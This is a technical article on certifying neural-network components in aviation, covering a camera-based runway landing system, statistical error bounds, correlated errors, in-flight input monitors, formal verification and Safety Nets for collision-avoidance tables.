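- On the second flight it twice locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The monitor that should reject unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched off. The team says that the later version easily catches this case.

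Eighteen approaches are far too few to establish a failure rate. Even if all had been faultless and independent, they would have shown only that fewer than 15% of approaches go wrong.

The assurance levels depend on who acts on the guidance. If the system only advises a pilot, wrong guidance without a warning counts as a major failure, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach. In a fully autonomous aircraft, which the team included only as an example, the same error counts as catastrophic because it could make the aircraft fly into the ground.

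| Function | Advisory use | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the runway | D | D |
| Landing guidance | C | A |
| Monitoring the system | C | A |

### The guarantees for the second network

The filter depends on how the network's errors are distributed, so the team bounded the mean and standard deviation of the errors instead of counting wrong answers. The network estimates a standard deviation for each of its six outputs, and the team divided each error by that estimate. A scaled error of 1 therefore equals one estimated standard deviation.

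The team assumed that these normalized errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ below 5. The observed mean of $n$ independent errors then lies within $z\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ of the true mean, where $z$ depends on the confidence level. The team allowed a total probability of one in ten million that any of its twelve ranges (six means and six standard deviations) would be wrong, which makes $z$ about 5.76. With σ = 5 and a million images, the margin on the mean is 0.029. A similar calculation for the squared errors bounds the standard deviation.

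| Output | Observed mean | Range for true mean | Observed standard deviation | Range for true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination angle | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.582 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
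| Bisector angle | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.506 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Distance to threshold | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

(The vanishing point is where the runway's sides would meet if extended, and the threshold is the near end of the runway.)

If the assumptions hold, the network is more accurate than its uncertainty estimates indicate, since all the standard deviations are below 1. However, four of the six ranges for the mean exclude zero, so those outputs have a small constant bias, although the filter's design assumes none.

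The million images are hypothetical. Balduzzi and colleagues measured the means and standard deviations on validation data and assumed "optimistically" that a million test images would give the same values. The validation landings kept out of training contained at most about 8,000 images. With 8,000 images, the margin on the mean would be 0.32 instead of 0.029, larger than any observed mean. The project had no test set, and the team left out one runway on which the network's errors were clearly biased. The table therefore illustrates the method and does not certify this network.

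The assumption of normality matters most for rare failures. The team's plots show that the errors depart from a normal distribution mostly at the extremes, where a dangerous error would lie. Under a normal distribution, an error at least ten standard deviations from the mean practically never happens. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, such errors could occur on up to 1% of images, by Chebyshev's inequality.

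### Filtering over successive images

With the tracking software, a mediocre network could be part of a reliable system, because the software drops a runway only after the first network has missed it in several images in a row. Suppose the network misses the runway in 10% of images and the software tracks it for five minutes, or 1,800 images. If the misses are independent, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a 1.6% chance of losing the track when the software drops the runway after five consecutive misses. Requiring ten misses lowers the chance to about one in six million, but the software may then have to extrapolate the runway's position for longer, up to 1.7 seconds.

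The same logic protects against false detections. To create a false track, the network must report a runway several times in a row, at positions that fit a plausible path. Random errors almost never do this, but a river with two bridges looks like a runway in every image. According to the team, the false detections in the flight tests came from real objects like this.

The Kalman filter also relies on independence. Averaging twelve independent errors, two seconds' worth, makes the typical error about 3.5 times smaller, but averaging does not reduce the error if all twelve are the same. The team tested the filter by simulating 20 runs each of a straight and a curved approach, with network errors drawn from the distributions in the table above. The filter removed the large outliers. But the simulation drew a new error for every image, so it could not show what happens when errors persist from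 one image to the next, and 20 runs are too few to reveal rare failures.

### What correlated errors cost

Successive images are nearly identical, so if the network errs on one, it may well err on the next. This also weakens the test-set bound, which is derived for independent images. If errors persist for about 30 images, 10,000 images count as only about 333 independent ones, and the margin grows from 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points.

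Balduzzi and colleagues measured the correlation time of the second network's errors, which is roughly how far apart in time two images must be for their errors to be unrelated. Averaged over the real approaches in the training set, it was 2.72 seconds for the bisector angle, 3.00 for the left-right angle, 3.09 for the horizontal position of the vanishing point, 3.52 for its vertical position, and 3.36 for the inclination. At six images a second, that is 16 to 21 images. If right-or-wrong errors stayed correlated for as long, 10,000 images would be equivalent to about 470 to 610 unrelated ones, and the margin would be 6 to 7 percentage points. On one validation approach, the correlation time for the inclination was 6 seconds, or 36 images.

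These figures probably understate the problem. The calculation first subtracts the average error of each approach, so an error that stays constant throughout an approach doesn't count as correlation. The network makes this kind of error when it always misjudges a runway in the same way. The data came from 14 airports, and for such errors the number of airports matters more than the number of images.

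Correlation causes an even larger error in the calculation for the tracking software. Suppose the first network still misses the runway in 10% of images, but a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time. The correlation time is then 17 images, or 2.8 seconds, close to what the team measured for the other network. A run of misses begins on 1% of images, and 39% of those runs last for ten images or more. The software would lose the runway about seven times in five minutes, instead of once in six million five-minute periods. A test that counts errors per image would give both networks the same score, because they differ only in the order of their errors.

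The team calls the correlation it measured significant and recommends finding its cause, accounting for it in the analysis and using filters designed for correlated inputs. A company could also test whole landing approaches and count each as one trial. The analysis would then allow any correlation between errors within an approach, but approaches to the same runway in the same weather would still not be independent.

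### Using the bound in a safety assessment

Engineers routinely multiply the failure probabilities of pumps and sensors to estimate the risk of an accident. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes doing the same with learned components. A team would train a network, measure its error and calculate a generalization bound. If the bound was too high, the team would add data and repeat. Otherwise it would use the bound in the hazard analysis, where the resulting probability must stay below a tolerable rate. Using the bound instead of the measured error adds a safety margin. Standards for conventional software usually require no such calculation, so Kaindl and Kramer think systems with learned components could have better safety cases than conventional systems.

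For the advisory landing system, the major failure is wrong guidance without a warning, and its target is 1 in 100,000 flight hours. At one approach per flight hour, the system could meet this target, for example, if guidance were wrong in one approach in 1,000 and the monitor missed one such case in 100. A company could support the first figure with 3,000 independent approaches without an error, about 75 hours of approach time, and the second with 300 cases of wrong guidance, all of which the monitor caught. Autonomous use has a target of one in a billion, so the same guidance would need a monitor that misses only one case in a million. Testing that monitor would take 3 million examples of wrong guidance.

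The monitor's miss rate has to come from cases in which the guidance is wrong. If the monitor and the guidance rely on the same camera, haze may cause both to fail at once, and a miss rate measured in clear weather would be far too low.

Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the complexity bounds of 2020 differed from measured errors "by magnitudes". Test-set bounds largely fix this, but the proposed loop of adding difficult cases until the bound is low enough changes the distribution of the data. It also reuses the test data unless the team collects a fresh set each time. Kaindl and Kramer recognize the change in distribution and describe their use of statistics as partly heuristic. They suggest classifiers that give no answer outside their range, and separate error rates for separate conditions, much as hardware has different failure rates at different temperatures. Separate rates would reveal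 whether a network fails in haze, but each condition would need its own large test set.

Data from service could add to the sample. Kaindl and Kramer note that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 describes how to estimate failure probabilities from the past operation of exactly the same software. Under objective EXP-09, EASA asks applicants for a means of recording operational data and expects the recordings to support trend analyses and statistical studies. Someone would still have to establish the right answer in each case, and the sample would have to be collected again if the network were retrained.

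A hazard analysis also has no obvious place for δ. A bound at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of being false, while the aviation targets are average probabilities with no confidence level. Someone has to decide how large a δ is acceptable.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) would give part of that decision to a public authority. The authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. (They call these δ and ε, which have different meanings here.) A statistical tool would then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system would pass or fail. The tool needs no access to the network's weights, and anyone can repeat the test against the same published threshold. This separates the value judgement from the engineering and prevents a developer from adjusting the target after seeing the results.

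The tool, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they do not, and calculates how often an alteration would cause an error. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. On small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact calculation is possible, RoMA came within 1% of the true probability in under 16 minutes.

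That accuracy is useful for comparing networks but too coarse for aviation's strictest targets. A Hoeffding margin of one in a billion at δ = 1% would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. For a single input, RoMA needs fewer samples because it extrapolates from a normal curve, though Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always fit one. gRoMA also examines only inputs that the network classified correctly, so it measures how well correct answers survive small disturbances. A runway that the network misses outright would not count against the network.

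## The assumption that test data match operation, and methods that avoid it

Complexity bounds and test-set bounds both assume that the examples are independent draws from the operating distribution. If the images are dependent, developers can estimate the effect as a reduction in the effective sample size. A mismatch between the test data and operation is worse, because developers cannot tell from the test data how large it is. In the derivation of the test-set bound, the terms $Z_i = E_{\text{out}} - \ell_i$ have mean zero only if the test images come from the distribution that $E_{\text{out}}$ averages over. The VC argument requires the same match, since its hypothetical second sample represents the inputs in flight. If the images come from a different distribution, the theorem still holds, but it bounds the error rate on that distribution rather than the error rate in operation.

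### When the mix of conditions changes

The network in the earlier example errs on half of the hazy images, which make up 1% of the data, and on about 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 1%, and the binomial bound of 1.26% from 10,000 test images holds as long as haze stays that rare, even though the network is unsafe in haze.

If the operator moves the aircraft to a coast where 20% of the images are hazy, the error rate becomes 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 10.4%. This is eight times the bound, although the network hasn't changed.

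There is a general limit on this kind of damage. Let $P$ be the distribution of the test data and $Q$ the one in service, and let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs. For right-or-wrong scoring,

$$E_Q \le E_P + \tau$$

In the example, τ is 19 percentage points, so the error rate can't exceed 20%. But a company would have to know τ, and it has no practical way to estimate τ for images. Cima and colleagues point out that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels is a point in a space of 786,432 dimensions. The images that a camera could take occupy a small part of that space, and that part is hard to describe.

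Cima and colleagues also want developers to check for regions of the input space where the network performs poorly despite a good average, for instance by computing the mean error on subsets of that space. This works only for conditions that someone has thought of and labelled.

### What EASA asks of the data

EASA pairs the bounds with requirements meant to make the assumption plausible. The applicant must define the ODD, show that the data are complete and representative, keep the test set independent, and monitor the inputs in service.

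Development and operational data must both be samples from the space the ODD describes. Developers can choose the development data, but they can only restrict or monitor the conditions the aircraft encounters in operation.

Completeness, which means coverage of the whole ODD, can conflict with representativeness. If a team flies extra approaches in haze to collect more hazy images, the data become more complete but less representative, and the unweighted average error no longer estimates the error rate in service.

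To test whether a data set is representative, engineers can reduce each image to a few numbers that describe the flight, such as altitude, speed and time of day, or the picture, such as brightness, contrast and amount of texture. Standard statistical tests can then check whether these numbers follow an expected distribution. If the altitudes have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but correct altitudes prove little about the images. Preprocessing can also hide a discrepancy. For example, software can brighten a dark image until it passes a brightness check, but the result may contain less detail than a picture taken in good light.

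Randomly splitting the recordings is not enough to make a test set independent. Cima and colleagues mention that a network could learn to recognize helicopters by a brand logo. If every helicopter in the recordings carries the logo, those in the test images will too, and the test error will be misleadingly low.

### The runway project's own check

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the landing system's data with its operational design domain (ODD). They divided the possible aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, using ten intervals for each of three parameters, and found training or validation images in about 700. Most of the empty cells corresponded to approaches that are dangerous to fly, such as steep ones far to the side of the runway. The data also lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres, and the team wanted more images in bad weather. They called the data "not complete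 enough", which they had expected given their modest collection effort.

The 70% figure is generous, because a cell counts as covered if it contains a single image. It also depends on how the grid is defined. Coverage would be 100% with one interval per parameter, whereas adding four seasons and five kinds of weather would increase the number of cells from 1,000 to 20,000. The team could fill some gaps with altered or synthetic images, but it would then have to show that errors on those images resemble errors on real ones.

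Most of the bias in the network's validation errors came from runways that were absent from the training data, not from position, and a full grid of positions would not have revealed it. The sample of runways also needs to be large. If a team tested the network at 14 randomly chosen new airports and found no problems, it could say with 95% confidence only that the network has problems at fewer than about 19% of airports. Getting below 1% would take about 300 airports with no problems.

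The project did not estimate the operating distribution. Balduzzi and colleagues saw it as a good sign that most of their data clustered around normal approach angles. They wrote that a production-level analysis should estimate the distribution and check the data against it. Their calculated ranges for the network's errors therefore depend on the assumption that the data were representative, which nobody had established.

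### Monitoring in flight

A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs checks whether a camera image is of the kind the network was developed for. The landing system's monitor rejects an image when a score based on the network's estimated uncertainty is too high. Balduzzi and colleagues evaluated it on validation images and on false detections from flight (image crops that contain no runway). At their chosen threshold, they report a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. Recall rises in their table as the threshold becomes more lenient, so the figures evidently refer to accepted images. On that reading, the monitor rejected 3.6% of the valid images, mostly those showing runways that were far off, very close or hard to see, and 1.4% of the images it accepted were false detections.

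This is good evidence that the monitor can tell runways from other objects, but much weaker evidence that it can flag unfamiliar runways. The evaluation counted the validation images as valid inputs, including those of runways on which the network was biased, so the monitor scored better when it accepted them. The team also selected the threshold on the same images, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

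A monitor that judges one image at a time also can't detect a change in the mix of conditions. In the example above, the development data include hazy images, so each one looks familiar whether haze makes up 1% of the images or 20%. People can detect the change only by comparing frequencies over many flights, after the aircraft has made them.

Cima and colleagues want developers to quantify the probability that an unfamiliar input gets past the monitor. This is difficult to do by sampling because inputs outside the operating distribution don't come from any known distribution. A company can therefore measure the miss rate only for the kinds of unfamiliar input it thought to collect.

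Some engineers would rely much more on monitoring. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes an architecture in which a monitor watches a complex function that nobody has fully assured, and switches control to a simple, trusted recovery function if it detects danger. EASA does not recognize the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. Cima and colleagues accept the idea for cases such as an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the runway centreline while taxiing. In that case, the monitor can check the aircraft's position by satellite navigation, and the recovery function can usually just brake.

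Cima and colleagues object to relying on a monitor and a recovery function as a general solution. An aircraft in the air can't stop, so the recovery function may be the hardest part to design. To recognize wrong landing guidance, the monitor may need to interpret the scene as well as the network does, which would make it just as hard to assure. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, and the landing system could still fail on every approach. They conclude that the network, the tracking software and the monitor should together carry a high assurance level, which developers can't lower by adding a fallback.

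### Proving an error limit in every region

If developers could check every input, they would not need a sample, and the distribution of inputs would not matter. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has developed a method of this kind for networks with a few inputs that have known limits. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* had already examined formal methods for learning assurance. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes the newer method. Engineers divide the input space into regions and try to prove, for each one, that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point. Where the proof fails, they generate more data, split the region and try again.

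The proofs use abstract interpretation, which carries ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron outputs $2x - 3y + 1$, or zero if that is negative, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3. The next layer takes this range as its input, and so on through the last layer. The ranges tend to come out too wide because the calculation ignores that two neurons share the same $x$. A proof can therefore fail even where the network is accurate, though using smaller regions reduces the excess width.

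The network's range is only half of the comparison. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) sets out the other half. If the correct answer lies between $l$ and $u$ throughout a region, and the network's output between $l'$ and $u'$, the error there is at most

$$e = \max(u' - l,\; u - l')$$

For example, if the correct answer lies between 40 and 42 and the output between 41 and 43.5, the error is at most 3.5. The largest $e$ over all regions bounds the error across the whole input space. This bound has no δ and holds for any distribution of inputs within that space.

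Clavière reports that the company verified the generalization of a neural-network avionics function in this way. The method only works for functions with few inputs, because with 100 intervals per input, three inputs give a million regions and six give a trillion. Exact verification also limits the size of the network. Levy and Perl note that it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case, and they consider it intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. Abstract interpretation avoids much of that computation by accepting ranges that are wider than the true ones.

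The method also needs someone who can supply the correct answer wherever a region has to be split. If only part of the input space is verified, the input distribution matters again. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) shows that the benefit to a statistical bound depends on how often inputs fall in the verified part.

### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, start from a case where the correct answers are already known. The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems uses large tables that score each possible advisory in each situation. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. A neural network can replace the table and use far less memory, but it gets some entries wrong.

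To build a Safety Net, the developers run the trained network on every grid point in the table and store the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. In flight, the system gives the stored advisory if the current situation is among these exceptions, and otherwise uses the network's. Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. The numbers of grid points and exceptions below are derived from their figures.

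| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions, roughly | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both fit in the 512 MB. A less accurate network would need a longer list of exceptions, but the combined system would still agree with the table everywhere on the grid, so the network's accuracy affects only how much memory the system needs. For VCAS, the networks miss about one point in 45, and the exceptions take up over 99% of the space.

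Christensen and colleagues claim that the generalization gap is "identically zero by construction". This is correct on the grid, because the system makes no errors at any grid point and its error rate is therefore zero under every distribution over those points. The developers used the same data for training, validation and testing, which would invalidate an ordinary evaluation but is harmless when the data are the entire input space. They say "the problem is not generalization" but the compression of a known function.

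But aircraft don't stay on grid points. The Safety Net moves each real situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate the scores between points, so the two can give different advice. Suppose that a left turn scores 6 and a right turn 5 at point A, and that left scores 0 and right 9 at point B. For an aircraft 40% of the way from A to B, interpolation gives 3.6 for left and 6.6 for right, so the table-based system advises a right turn. The Safety Net uses the scores at A, the nearer point, and advises a left turn. HCAS has 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°, which displaces the other aircraft by almost 800 feet at a range of 10,000 feet.

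The claim of a zero gap doesn't extend to continuous flight. Christensen and colleagues limit their guarantee to the discretized ODD and leave proofs for the space between grid points to future work. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues built an earlier Safety Net with such proofs, covering 304,000 boxes instead of points, but only for one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

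Scale is a further obstacle. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, against 53,792 in HCAS. Checking them all would take less than seven hours at the HCAS speed of 20 microseconds per answer. Storing the exceptions would be harder, because at the HCAS error rate each network would have about 4.2 million of them, compared with fewer than 200 in HCAS.

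The guarantee is also limited by the quality of the table, because a Safety Net reproduces any bad advice the table contains. But engineers can examine and simulate the table separately by conventional means, and the network adds no new errors at the points they have examined.

### Why camera systems still need statistics

A camera system has no such table. With 8-bit colour, the number of possible 512-by-512-pixel images has about 1.9 million digits. Even a sparse grid of images would need a correct answer for each one, and Cima and colleagues describe the true function from images to answers as too complex to implement explicitly.

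Some researchers replace the table with a model of how images arise. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* divides the possible states of the world, such as the position of the camera, into regions, and uses an observation process to turn each state into an image. The state supplies the correct answer, and the process limits which images can occur. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) applies a related idea to a camera-based landing controller. It divides the state space into small regions and calculates where the aircraft goes from the centre of each one. It then bounds how much the result could differ for other starting points in the region, and checks the resulting map of movements for violations.

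These proofs cover only the images that the camera model can produce. If the model draws a runway as clean lines on a plain background, the proof does not cover haze, shadows, worn markings or the river with two bridges. The engineers are then assuming that the camera model matches operation, instead of assuming that the test data do, and photographs from real flights probably match operation better than the model does.

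An advantage of sampling is that the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 independent examples is the same whether the network has three inputs or 786,432, and the developers need correct answers only for those 10,000. If a network sometimes misses a runway altogether, it's impossible to prove that its error is always small, but sampling can still estimate how often it fails, and a safety assessment can use that rate.

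Developers can make the statistical argument less dependent on the mix of conditions by testing each condition separately. Suppose the ODD has $K$ conditions and the network makes no errors on $n$ independent examples of each. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate in every condition is then below

$$\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}$$

For 50 conditions and δ = 1%, about 850 examples of each condition, or 42,500 in total, put every condition's error rate below 1%. The overall error rate is then below 1% for any mix of the 50 conditions, so the bound would still hold on the hazy coast. The team could also collect hazy images on purpose, because the data no longer have to match how often haze occurs. The network in the example would fail this test at once. The remaining assumptions are that the examples within each condition resemble those in service and that no condition is missing from the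 50.

If an operating condition has a finite number of possible values, a company could also test all of them. For example, if the ODD allows only 200 named runways and the company tests the system at each one, the network never has to generalize to a new runway, and the statistics have to cover only weather, light and the aircraft's position. The product would be limited to those 200 runways, and the company would need new tests whenever the markings on one of them changed.
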